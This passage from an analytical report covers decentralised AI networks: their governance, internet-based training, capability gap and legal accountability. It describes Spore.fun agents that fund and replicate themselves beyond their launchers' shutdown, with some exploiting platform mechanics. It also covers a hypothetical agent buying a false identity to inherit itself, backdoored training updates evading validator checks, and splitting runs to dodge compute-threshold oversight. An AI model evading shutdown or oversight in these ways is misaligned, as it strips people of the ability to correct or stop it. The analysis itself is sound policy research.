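Many DAOs at least hold votes. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research on DAOs. In one study of 342 DAOs, voters who each had more than 5% of the voting power on a proposal together held 76.2% of it. Average turnout was about 6.3%, compared with 70–80% in ordinary corporations. Another study found that in 7.54% of 872 DAOs, project insiders had enough votes on average to decide the result alone.

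That last figure also means that in more than nine out of ten DAOs, the known insiders needed at least some help from others, which is encouraging for supporters. But researchers can only count the insiders they identify, and anonymous voters can form secret alliances. People can also buy voting power for a single decision. In 2024 a large holder known as Humpy bought enough tokens in the lending project Compound to pass a proposal that sent part of the project's reserves to a vault Humpy controlled.

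Blockchains that rely on staking have a similar pattern. Motepalli and Jacobsen (2025), in *Decentralization in PoS Blockchain Consensus*, examined ten of them, using data mostly from October 2024. Validators with a third of the stake can stop these blockchains from working or block particular transactions, and between 3% and 16% of the validators were enough to reach that share. On Polygon, four of the 105 validators were enough, and twelve could have rewritten the record. None of the ten blockchains had an HHI much above 0.05, which is too low to concern regulators who use the measure for markets.

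*Does Delegation Deliver?* follows Solana, a much larger network, from December 2024 to March 2026. About 20 validators held a third of the stake throughout. The total number of validators fell from 1,397 to 775, so the share of validators needed to reach a third of the stake rose from 1.4% to 2.6%. That share rose only because small validators left, so the increase doesn't show that control became less concentrated. Up to 45% of validators were losing money at some point, largely because of the fixed costs that the BIS described.

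Solana also shows that delegation does little to spread control. The number of delegators grew from 450,000 to about 600,000, yet between 10 and 17 accounts controlled a third of the delegated stake. Some of these accounts belong to exchanges or staking pools, which choose validators on behalf of many owners. The others include programmes meant to help small validators. These programmes direct stake to validators who need it, but they also determine which validators survive. About 71% of the validators who left had once received support from the Solana Foundation's programme and became unprofitable after losing it. Delegators generally cared more about low commissions and approval from the programme than about reliability.

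A group with a third of Solana's stake can stop the blockchain but, unlike Bittensor's Triumvirate, can't write new rules for it. The studies measure the power to interrupt or censor, which may be much more or much less concentrated than the power to change the software.

The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance is a comparable case within AI. Goertzel's SingularityNET and two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, agreed in 2024 to merge their tokens into one. Ocean Protocol's foundation left in October 2025. Humayun Sheikh, the head of Fetch.ai, then accused Ocean of converting about 661 million of its own tokens into 286 million of the shared ones and sending most of them to exchanges and a trading firm. Ocean denied wrongdoing. Anyone could see the tokens move on the blockchain but not who controlled the wallet, so Sheikh offered a $250,000 reward for the identities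 of the people behind it.

Like Covenant, Ocean could leave because it was an organisation with its own team and assets. Someone with a few hundred dollars' worth of the shared token could only sell, probably after the price had fallen.

### What this does to the three positions

The most damaging fact for supporters is that Bittensor does not meet their third premise, that nobody can change the network's rules alone. A government that wanted to change Bittensor could write to three keyholders, much as the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic. It might have trouble if they lived in different countries or refused, but the network would be better protected if there were no keyholders.

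The evidence better supports the claim that outsiders can take part. More than 100,000 wallets mined on Bittensor in under two years, and although some people surely had several, nobody needed a job at a large AI company to join. Leaving also had some effect. Covenant's exit was expensive for everyone who held TAO and led to a new rule within three months, though not the one Covenant's complaint called for.

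Critics are right that few people are in charge, but their main explanation, that rich holders will buy up the votes, doesn't fit Bittensor very well because it has no votes to buy. The founders' organisation has held the keys from the beginning and hasn't yet given them up. Token voting might spread power there, since even a committee of 32 large holders and subnet owners is broader than a group of three, though the DAO and Solana figures suggest that power wouldn't spread very far.

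Bittensor's documentation openly describes its formal structure, including who holds the keys and how they work. But outsiders can't see how the keyholders make decisions or how much Steeves influences them, and a public blockchain doesn't record either.

This case supports the third position most, mainly because so much depended on particular rules. A change to one formula nearly doubled the number of subnets that someone could take over for under 1,000 TAO, and another change cut that number to five. The position's demand for someone whom the law can reach is also more realistic than it might seem, because the Opentensor Foundation is a named organisation with officers and lawyers.

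Steeves said in May that the foundation intends to dissolve once the protocol has taken over its work, and that its Canadian lawyers had found the plan unusual. If the foundation closes before the reviewers take their seats, someone will still hold the three keys, but a court will no longer have an organisation to address.

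## Whether these networks can rival the largest developers

Even if a network's members shared power equally, it would do little to limit the largest AI developers if its models were too weak for those developers' customers to switch to. A network can run models that companies have published, but then it depends on those companies for the next version. To be independent, it has to train its own. But its members' computers connect over the internet, which is far slower than the cables inside a data centre.

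### Training over the internet

Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. In a data centre, the chips share their results after every step. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) this way over typical home internet connections would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

Networks get around this by sharing results less often and sending less data each time. Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI trained on Bittensor, is the largest example. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a cycle that participants repeat thousands of times:

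1. Everyone starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on their own share of the data for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes.
2. Each participant's software subtracts the new parameters from the old ones, compresses the difference and uploads it.
3. A validator tests a sample of these updates and chooses up to 20.
4. Everyone downloads the chosen updates and applies their average, so that all the copies match again.

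The last step follows the formula

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}-\frac{\alpha}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\hat\Delta_r$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $R$ is the number of chosen participants, and $\hat\Delta_r$ is participant $r$'s compressed update. The number $\alpha$ sets how far the shared model moves. It was 1 for most of the run, so each new model was roughly the average of the participants' models.

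A model with 72 billion parameters takes up 144 GB at two bytes per parameter. Uploading an update of that size at 100 megabits per second would take about 3.2 hours. One training step took Covenant's participants about 40 seconds, so if they had shared after every step, they would have been waiting more than 99% of the time. If they shared after every 30 steps, they would train for 20 minutes and still wait 3.2 hours. Compressing the update a hundredfold as well cuts the upload to about two minutes, so participants could train for about 91% of the time.

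Each participant must also download everyone else's update, which with 20 participants would keep the same connection busy for another 36 minutes per round. Covenant's participants had faster connections, and Lidin and colleagues report that communication took an average of 70 seconds per round.

Their software shrank each update by a factor of about 146. It divided the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each of these takes 2 bits for a rounded value and 12 bits for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072. The software saved what it left out and added most of it to the next update, so it eventually sent small changes too.

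These shortcuts reduce the model's quality somewhat. Epoch AI notes that, with a similar method, going from one participant to eight wastes about a third of the computing power. If that trend continued to 10,000 participants, a network would need about six times as much computing power as a data centre to produce an equally good model.

Open participation also lets people try to collect pay for useless or copied work. Covenant's validator tested a participant's update by measuring how much it reduced the model's errors on small samples of that participant's assigned data and of other data. An honest update should help more with the assigned data, so an update that helped more with the other data received a negative score. The software also adjusted the size of updates to stop any one participant from dominating the average. These checks are better suited to catching lazy work than deliberate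 sabotage, and they would probably miss an update that trained the model to misbehave only when its input contained a rare phrase.

### What outsiders did and what one team kept

Anyone was allowed to help train Covenant-72B, but few people could afford to. At least 70 participants contributed, with an average of 16.9 in each round. Each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*.

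The Covenant run was cheap by the standards of large developers. A participant processed about 11.8 million tokens of text per round, so the full 1.1 trillion took roughly 33,000 participant-hours. At $50 per participant-hour, that comes to about $1.6 million, and a start-up could have rented the same chips. Covenant showed that strangers can train a fairly large model together, but not that they can gather more computing power than any single company could afford.

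Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Meta's model 84.3%. The two also differed in their data and training methods, so the scores don't isolate the effect of training over the internet. Jack Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies these networks are meant to counterbalance, but Covenant's own choice to compare its model with LLaMA-2 supports his view.

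Covenant AI kept control of much of the work. It chose the model's design and training data, changed the training schedule partway through, and fine-tuned the model into a chat version without using the network. Participants exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company. A month after the paper came out, Covenant left Bittensor in the dispute that The Block reported.

An earlier project, *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), gave outsiders the narrower job of generating answers for reinforcement learning. The project used this method to improve QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that could already reason through problems. The model attempts problems in maths and coding, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful reasoning more likely. Generating answers suits the internet because outsiders can keep working with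 a slightly old version of the model while the next one arrives. Sending out each 62 GB version took 14 minutes on average.

Epoch AI counts more than 800 contributing machines, which together did about 4.5 times as much computing as the cluster that trained the model. Each machine also sent a kind of fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, so validators could check that it had run the right model. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the answers. A machine that failed the check lost its deposit and its place in the pool. A formula assigned the problems, so nobody could pick easy ones.

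Prime Intellect, the start-up behind INTELLECT-2, made every change to the model on its own trusted cluster. Central servers assigned the work and distributed new versions of the model, and trusted validators checked the answers. Hu and Rong cite INTELLECT-2 and Covenant-72B as examples of training becoming fully decentralised, but this overstates how much control either team gave up.

INTELLECT-2's gains over QwQ-32B were small too. It scored 78.8% against 76.6% on a 2024 mathematics competition and 64.9% against 64.8% on the 2025 edition, but was slightly worse at following instructions. Kryś and colleagues mention later tests in which it seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, though the cause may have been a general problem with reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect trained the next model in the series, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

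### Letting smaller computers take part

Covenant's method requires every participant to hold the whole model. Networks can instead split a model between participants, with each running a few layers and passing the results on. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, used this approach for Orion-100B, a 100-billion-parameter model, on 48 chips in five American data centres. Each chip cost about $1.25 an hour, and training ran about 65% as fast as it would have with the chips in one place.

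However, Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days to save money. By then it had processed 1.1 billion tokens of text, a thousandth of Covenant's total. At that rate, it would have taken more than five years to match Covenant. Cruz presents Orion-100B as a test of the system, and it wasn't yet open to outsiders.

*Agora* (2026) provides better evidence that ordinary people can join. It describes Pluralis-8B, a model from the company where Alexander Long works. Contributors trained it on 330 machines over 40 days. Most of the machines were consumer graphics cards on ordinary internet connections, and their owners could join or leave during training. The model has 8.6 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as Covenant-72B.

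After Covenant left, Bittensor turned the same subnet into a contest called Teutonic. Each miner takes the current best model, trains it alone and submits the result. If it predicts text measurably better, it becomes the new best model, and its owner collects the subnet's rewards. This avoids most of the communication problem, because miners exchange only finished models. But no model can be larger than a single miner can train, and the network discards unsuccessful submissions. Only 203 of 2,163 challenges succeeded over 70 days, according to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*.

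TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* reported that Jacob Steeves had promised to train a model with a trillion parameters. The contest ended in August 2026 with a model of 8.6 billion parameters. That model did impressively for its size, averaging 62.3% across 11 tests, against 57.6% for Covenant-72B. But its developers haven't identified the training datasets or reported whether test questions had leaked into them. Miners could also choose their own training data, which might have included text generated by a large company's model.

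### How far behind the networks are

More conventional public projects have gone further without needing a crypto token. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a model with 535 billion parameters that uses 23 billion of them for each token of text. The Marin project has about ten full-time staff and publishes its code, data and results while the model trains. It was due to finish the main stage of training on 1 December 2026. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) reports on training a model of about a trillion parameters on shared public computers in the European Union.

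As a rough rule, training takes six calculations for each parameter in use, per token of text. The table's figures come from this rule, except the one for xAI's Grok 4, which is Epoch AI's approximate estimate.

| Model | Parameters in use | Tokens of text | Calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |
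| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Marin 535B (2026, planned) | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 4 (2025) | undisclosed | undisclosed | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

Training Covenant-72B therefore took about a thousandth of the computing power used to train a leading model from the year before. It is also well behind open-weight models from companies. DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, was trained on more than 13 times as much text, and Chinese companies have released stronger models since.

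Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest AI training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20 times a year since 2020, while the largest runs overall had recently grown about 5 times a year. If both rates continued, the networks would catch up in about five and a half years. To judge whether they could grow that large, Epoch AI looked at how much computing power other networks had attracted. At their peak, Folding@home's volunteers could in theory have completed a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, about the scale of GPT-4, in 100 days. Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for an AI site capable of a run of 3 × 10²⁷ calculations.

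The comparisons with Folding@home and Bitcoin both overstate what AI networks could achieve. Kryś and colleagues warn that Folding@home's figure doesn't translate directly to AI, because the calculations are so different. Bitcoin's specialised machines can't train models, so Bitcoin shows only how much money a token can attract. Epoch AI concluded that networks were unlikely to catch up with the largest developers this decade, mainly because they would struggle to gather enough chips.

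Growth also seems to have slowed in 2026. If it had continued at 20 times a year, the largest run by December would have used about ten times as much computing power as Covenant-72B did in March, but no run of that size appears to have taken place.

### What the networks still need from large companies

The Decentralization Research Center found that people have built working alternatives everywhere except in chip manufacturing and the largest training runs. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to store data, run models or build applications without a large company. But a network that runs models for thousands of people still needs somebody to train those models and somebody to make the chips.

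INTELLECT-2 shows how much a network can depend on other companies' models. Alibaba had done nearly all the work of making the model capable, and Prime Intellect used another company's model to choose problems of suitable difficulty. Covenant avoided this dependence by training from scratch, but its model was much weaker than the best open-weight models.

Training from scratch doesn't remove the dependence on chips. Covenant-72B and Orion-100B both used Nvidia chips. Marin relies on computing power donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The project trained an earlier model on Google's chips, but Google is hardly more independent as a supplier. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to keep working because of this dependence. New training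 methods change where the chips can be, but a network still needs many of them.

The start-ups that design these networks depend mostly on investors. By mid-2025 the best-known ones had together raised about $145 million, including $50 million for Nous Research and $43 million for Gensyn. That would pay for about half a percent of a one-gigawatt AI site, based on Epoch AI's figures. Prime Intellect had hoped to match OpenAI's o3 model by the end of 2025. Three months later, Lidin and colleagues compared the largest model trained over the internet with a model from 2023.

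Better methods for decentralized training may not close the gap either, because large developers can use them too. Google DeepMind and Meta have done much of the research on this kind of training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how one developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

### Why a larger network would be harder to govern

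A government could have stopped Covenant's run fairly easily, because it had about 17 participants at a time, who needed expensive hardware and all used the same storage company. To worry the largest developers, a network would probably need thousands of participants in many countries, who could replace one another and coordinate without a central server. Kryś and colleagues warn that authorities might have no obvious place to intervene in such a network. Long described the same problem of a model that nobody can switch off.

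Training methods that need little communication would also make a large training run harder to notice. Many proposals for regulating AI apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. These methods would help a developer avoid such a limit by splitting one run between several cloud providers, each of which would see only a small job. Participants in training INTELLECT-1, an earlier Prime Intellect model, exchanged data only once every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues point out that a developer could wait even longer between exchanges to disguise the pattern, and that cloud providers would have to share information to detect it.

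Supporters therefore face a choice between a small network, which is easy to control but barely affects the largest developers, and one large enough to affect them, which might be beyond anyone's control. Size alone doesn't put a network beyond control, however. Hundreds of machines contributed to INTELLECT-2, yet Prime Intellect could have ended the training at any time. Marin is a larger project than Covenant's and has a named organisation in charge. But a government could pressure whoever can shut a network down, and many supporters want a network precisely to prevent such pressure.

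Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised AI is good overall, but suggest that governments may not need to intervene if it stays well behind the best models and society develops adequate defences. The networks' weakness, though disappointing to supporters, is therefore a good reason for governments to leave them alone for now.

### Whether an alternative has to match the best models

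Supporters can reply that a weaker model still limits what large developers can charge. Suppose the best model is worth $100 a month to a business, and a free model is worth $60 but costs $10 to run. The business gains $50 from the free model, so it won't pay more than $50 for the best one. If the free model falls further behind and is worth only $20, the developer can charge up to $90. The free model sets no limit on the price of work that only the best model can do.

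The same applies to exclusion. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, customers could have moved their routine work to a weaker model, but not work that needed Fable 5's full ability. The Decentralization Research Center also argues that alternatives don't have to match the most capable systems, and it found that the safety debate about those systems doesn't cover most alternatives. Such alternatives are useful to many people, but they don't reduce the power that comes from owning a system nobody else can match.

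Networks might do better where they have data that large developers lack. Kryś and colleagues give the example of recordings from cars, which the cars' owners may not want to give to an AI company. A network could train a model on such data without moving it from the owners' computers, and that model might be better at particular jobs than a much larger one.

For general use, open-weight models from companies already limit prices and exclusion better than any model a network has trained. Networks would matter more if those companies stopped publishing their models, as Long expects them to. People would then at least know how to train a usable model together, though judging by Covenant's results, that model might be two or three years out of date.

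## What changes when no one outside can hold a network to account

A network can do harm long before its models rival the best, since even an agent running on a two-year-old model can cheat a pensioner. If a company runs the agent, the pensioner can sue and a regulator can order the company to stop. Hu and Rong argue that a decentralised network can make both remedies ineffective. Experience with cryptocurrency suggests that they are right about the software but too pessimistic about everything around it.

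### Six layers and two gaps

Hu and Rong divide an AI system into six layers and ask who controls each one. The harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions, memory, tools and limits.

| Layer | Easy to control | Hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A company keeps the model on its own servers | Anyone can download, alter and share it |
| Training | One company's data centre | Many strangers' computers |
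| Computing | A large cloud company | Home computers, or an open market where anyone can rent out chips |
| Harness | A company's own app | Published code that anyone can copy and change |
| Identity | A verified human owner | No traceable owner |
| Ownership | One party can override the agent | Nobody can |

A system can cause trouble without being in the right-hand column on every row. Someone could build an agent from a model that Meta has published and a harness copied from the internet, run it on computers rented from strangers, and pay them from an anonymous wallet. Meta can't recall the model, the harness's author has never heard of the agent, and the wallet isn't linked to a name. Meta and the harness's author could each truthfully tell a court that they don't control the agent.

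A self-governing network can create an accountability gap, where nobody can find a responsible party, or an incapacitation gap, where the responsible party can't change or stop the network. Either gap makes a court order useless, and a network can have both.

Hu and Rong say that partial decentralisation "compounds" across the six layers. But a regulator may need only one layer where it can intervene. Suppose each layer has a 70% chance of being out of reach, independently of the others. The chance that all six are is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, so the regulator would have about an 88% chance of finding somewhere to intervene. Real layers aren't independent, because someone who hides the owner will probably also choose computers that are hard to shut down. Some layers also give little control even when their owner cooperates, as with a model that people have already downloaded. Still, the example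 shows that partial decentralisation isn't enough for the argument unless agents can also move when someone puts pressure on one layer, for instance from a cloud company to an open market for chips. Hu and Rong expect this to become cheaper, but they don't measure how easily agents can do it now.

Hu and Rong's main example of a system that is decentralised on nearly every layer is Spore.fun, an experiment that began in 2024. Its agents hold their own money, issue their own tokens, pay for their own computing and create new agents when they do well. They run on sealed hardware, which hides a program even from the machine's owner. Hu and Rong say that the people who launched the agents can't inspect them, take their money or shut them down, and that the agents had produced five generations of offspring by May 2026.

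Hu and Rong also say that such systems have no human principal, meaning a person on whose behalf the agent acts. This claim is less convincing for Spore.fun. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) identifies its developer as Marvin Tong of the Phala Network, whose sealed computers the agents use. A court would know whom to contact, though he might say he can't stop the agents. Spore.fun is therefore a much better example of the incapacitation gap than of the accountability gap.

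### Four things that regulation takes for granted

Licences, safety tests and fines all involve telling somebody what to do. Hu and Rong identify four conditions that must hold for this to work.

The first requirement is someone identifiable to notify. Courts have experimented with delivering legal papers to anonymous wallets as digital tokens. This may alert a wallet's owner to a lawsuit, but the court still doesn't know who the owner is.

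The European Union's AI Act has the same difficulty. Hu and Rong point out that even its exemptions for open-source models assume an identifiable provider, and that it doesn't address pseudonymous developers or agents that support themselves. An anonymous developer may well still be breaking the law, but the authorities have nobody to fine. The costs of compliance therefore fall on developers who give their names, which gives anonymous developers an advantage.

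Detectability means that outsiders can tell whether someone has broken a rule. Sealed hardware makes this harder. The pensioner still knows that the money is gone, and a public blockchain may show where it went, but the hardware hides how the agent decided to take it, which a court might need to know to establish negligence. Conventional agents have a milder version of this problem. Kolt (2025) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that monitoring and enforcement may fail even when an agent has a known user, because agents make decisions that people can't interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale.

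The third condition is jurisdiction, which means that some authority must have legal power over the people it gives orders to. A network's members can move to a country with looser rules, as Bitcoin miners did after China banned mining in 2021. But the miners still needed buildings and electricity, so they came under the power of other governments.

Hu and Rong consider the last condition, responsiveness, the most fundamental. It requires that whoever receives an order be able to carry it out. An ordinary company meets this condition because it can switch off its own servers. The three people who hold Bittensor's keys can change its software, so Bittensor currently meets the condition better than many companies' published models do. An agent on sealed hardware, with its own money and no override, would not meet it even if its creator wanted to help.

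### What courts have done with token networks

The best tests of this argument are precedents from finance, none of which involved an AI system. They concern trading, staking and payments, where the law was already detailed and the losses were easy to count.

In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, the US regulator for derivatives markets accused a DAO of offering trading with borrowed money without registering. The regulator delivered the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its forum. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 a federal judge in California entered a default judgment, treating the DAO as an unincorporated association that the regulator could sue. He imposed a fine and ordered the DAO to take down its website. The case shows that a group can't escape a lawsuit just by having no legal form, but it is a weak precedent because nobody argued the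 DAO's side. Closing a website also doesn't remove a smart contract from a blockchain.

In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Andrew Samuels sued the DAO and several investment firms that had backed it after he lost money on the token of Lido, a service that stakes people's Ethereum for them. In November 2024 another federal judge in California let the claims against three of the firms go ahead because, if Samuels's allegations were true, they could be general partners in Lido and so liable for its debts. He dismissed a fourth firm because Samuels had alleged too little about its involvement. This was an early ruling on the allegations, so it didn't establish that the three firms were partners.

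Both cases reduce the accountability gap, since they suggest that courts will look for the people behind a DAO, but they do little about the incapacitation gap. The main precedent for that gap is Tornado Cash, a service that makes cryptocurrency payments harder to trace.

Users of Tornado Cash deposit a fixed amount in a shared pool, such as one unit of Ethereum's currency, and later withdraw the same amount to a new wallet. A cryptographic proof shows that they made one of the deposits but doesn't reveal which. Smart contracts that nobody can change handle the deposits and withdrawals. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, alleging that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019.

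Governments also prosecuted the founders of Tornado Cash, but its contracts kept running throughout. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison in 2024 for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to break sanctions.

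Some users challenged the sanctions in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, and in November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The law allowed it to block foreign property, but the judges held that a contract nobody could change or control wasn't property, because nobody could own it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

On this reasoning, developers gain legal protection for their software by giving up the ability to correct it. Bittensor wouldn't currently get that protection, because its keyholders can still change the code.

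### How a service emptied while its code kept running

Hu and Rong conclude from the Tornado Cash case that neither the threat nor the fact of imprisonment affected how the protocol operated. This is true of the code, but the sanctions greatly affected how many people used it.

In *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) counted every deposit and withdrawal on three blockchains up to June 2025. Before the sanctions, people made more than 3,800 deposits and 2,200 withdrawals a week on Ethereum. Within a month of the sanctions, activity on all three blockchains had fallen by more than 90%, and the number of new users fell just as steeply. On Ethereum, the pools lost over two-thirds of their money within 18 months, and the largest pools shrank the fastest.

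The Treasury didn't have to change Tornado Cash's contracts to reduce its use. Large wallet providers disabled access to the service or displayed warnings. Companies that relay transactions to the blockchain refused to pass some on, and prominent developers distanced themselves from the project. Use fell by almost the same percentage on the two blockchains with weaker ties to American companies as on the third. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest this happened because the same wallets, with the same compliance software, serve all three. A service can therefore lose most of its users in many countries because of one country's sanctions, which weakens the argument about jurisdiction.

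The study's abstract mentions a partial recovery after the sanctions ended, but its weekly figures don't show one. By then the service had also become less useful. A pool with few deposits gives little privacy because there are fewer people to hide among, so each departure gave the remaining users another reason to leave.

The sudden fall on three blockchains in the same week makes the sanctions by far the most likely cause. The study can't show how much money laundering the sanctions prevented, because Cristodaro and colleagues counted only the official contracts, and some people may have moved to copies or private services. A few hundred transactions a week also continued on Ethereum, so anyone determined to use Tornado Cash still could.

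An AI network might survive this kind of pressure better in one respect, because a language model doesn't give worse answers when other customers leave. But if the network pays contributors in tokens, falling demand for them gives contributors a reason to leave too, and the network may eventually have too few machines.

### Who could put pressure on an AI network

Any AI network that uses ordinary money, websites and chips depends on companies that governments can reach. The Tornado Cash case suggests that pressure on these companies may be a way to hold such a network to account, though it doesn't show how well that would work.

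| Company | What it could cut off | How the network might cope |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | The easiest way to sell tokens for ordinary money | Foreign exchanges or private sales |
| Stablecoin issuer | An agent's dollar-based tokens | Payment in the network's own token |
| Hosting or storage company | Websites, model files and training updates | Members' own computers |
| Chip maker | New chips, and certificates for sealed hardware | Existing chips or another maker |

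Pressure on exchanges would probably affect a network like Bittensor fastest. Its miners pay for electricity and rented chips in ordinary money, so a token they can't easily sell is worth less to them. Pressure on chip makers would be slower, because nobody can recall the chips that members already own. It could work faster against agents that need sealed hardware, since the manufacturer has to vouch that it is genuine.

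The remedy is often less targeted than an order to one responsible company. If an exchange stops trading a network's token because one of the network's agents is a fraud, thousands of honest contributors lose income. The Tornado Cash sanctions likewise affected people who wanted privacy for lawful reasons. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest narrower measures, such as blocking particular addresses. For an AI network, an exchange could refuse deposits from the fraudulent agent's wallet without restricting anyone else. The agent could send its tokens through new wallets, but investigators can often trace the tokens on a public blockchain.

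This leverage is also a form of concentrated power. A government that can pressure three exchanges and two stablecoin issuers can harm a network that has done nothing wrong, and those companies may comply without a court examining the evidence. Supporters who objected to the export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 should expect the same problem here. An exchange or issuer, though, would have less reason to defend the network than Anthropic had to defend its own model.

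### When a system pays its own costs

Investors, like courts, are an outside check. A start-up usually stops if its investors lose patience, even if it has broken no law. An agent that earns enough to pay its own bills has no investors who could stop it.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines self-sovereign agents as AI systems that can sustain and extend their own operation without human involvement, and calls them a near-term possibility. They still seem rare. *Toward Web 4.0* classifies projects that combine AI and blockchains, and fully autonomous agents that fund themselves with their own income fall into one of the categories with the fewest projects.

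Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, write that an agent on a blockchain can't die but can go bankrupt. If its wallet is empty it stops, and if someone adds money decades later it can start again. An agent with savings $W$, monthly costs $c$ and monthly income $r$ can keep running for

$$T=\frac{W}{c-r}$$

months, as long as its costs are higher than its income. Suppose an agent has $12,000, spends $1,000 a month and has been earning $1,500. If customers learn that it is dishonest and its income falls to $200, it can continue for another 15 months. If it can also cut its costs to $200 by switching to a cheaper model, it can continue indefinitely.

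Customers can shut down an agent by refusing to pay it, but this works slowly and only if they want to do it. The people it harms may not be its customers. If an agent sells fake reviews, the shops that buy them may all be satisfied, while the shoppers who read them have no payments to withhold. Fraud is worse still, because the agent's income comes from its victims. Legal accountability matters most in these cases, since a court can act for people who have no economic power over the agent.

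There is some evidence that the need to make money still constrains these agents. Hu and Fangting report that under market pressure some of Spore.fun's agents survived and others died out. Hu co-wrote both papers that describe the experiment this way, so neither independently confirms the other. Market pressure also favours agents that make money, rather than agents that behave well. Hu and Fangting report that some agents exploited the mechanics of the platforms they used.

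A whole network can be harder to shut down by cutting off its money than one agent, because it pays its contributors by issuing tokens. Suppose a network issues 1,000 tokens a day, each worth $200, and a machine costs $100 a day to run. The tokens are worth $200,000, enough to support 2,000 machines. If a boycott cuts the price to $50, the tokens are worth $50,000 and 1,500 machines leave. The other 500 now receive two tokens a day each instead of half a token, so they still cover their costs and the network keeps running. To stop it, the boycott would have to push the price so low that too few machines remained to run the model.

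An agent may also keep trading after its owner dies or loses the password to a wallet, or after a DAO's members lose interest. Hu and Fangting explore this through a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir. They imagine thieves bribing officials to declare a living owner dead, which leads the designers to add more checks. An agent then buys a false human identity and names it as the heir, so that the agent can inherit itself.

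This thought experiment exposes a weakness in proposals that would make every agent register an owner: the register is only as reliable as its identity checks. It also suggests that a rule about owners should cover what happens when the owner is gone. Even just requiring somebody to renew an agent's permission to run each year would stop more abandoned agents than checking for an owner once.

### Who gains when liability is missing or misplaced

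A lack of accountability also affects who has power inside a network. Suppose five people secretly control 55% of the votes and change the rules so that 10% of all new tokens go to a company they own. In an ordinary company, the other shareholders could often sue the directors for enriching themselves. In the network, the other members may not know who the five are or that they are working together. They can sell their tokens, but this leaves the five in charge. Walch argues that the word "decentralised" can protect insiders, and this is the kind of harm that can result.

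Making every token holder liable could be just as bad, because it could drive out small members and leave the large ones. Suppose a network owes $1 million to people it has harmed, and a court can collect the whole amount from any member. A member with $500 in tokens earns $50 a year by staking them. If there is even a 0.1% chance each year of having to pay $100,000, the expected cost is $100 a year, twice the income, so it makes sense to sell. An investment fund with $10 million in tokens might earn $1 million a year, which is easily enough to pay for lawyers, insurance and a separate company to hold the tokens, so it can stay.

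The rule could also discourage voting. In the Ooki case, the regulator defined the DAO's members as the token holders who had voted, so the simplest way for a holder to avoid liability was to abstain. For example, three funds might each hold 10% of the tokens while thousands of small holders share the other 70%. If everyone votes, the funds cast 30% of the votes. If small holders with 50% of all tokens decide that voting is too risky, the funds cast 30 out of every 50 votes, or 60%, and gain a majority without buying more tokens.

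These examples illustrate incentives and don't measure what token holders did after the ruling. Many small holders have probably never heard of Ooki, and most didn't vote even before the ruling. A regulator would also have little reason to pursue someone holding $500 in tokens.

A better rule would make people liable in proportion to their control. The Lido ruling is closer to this, because the judge distinguished between firms by how deeply Samuels said they were involved. Under such a rule, a small holder who votes twice a year would face little liability, and a firm that helped run the project couldn't escape it by being one of thousands of holders. But the rule would also give people a reason to conceal their control, so it would work much better if networks published the reports on token ownership that Halaburda wants.

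### What American crypto law rewards

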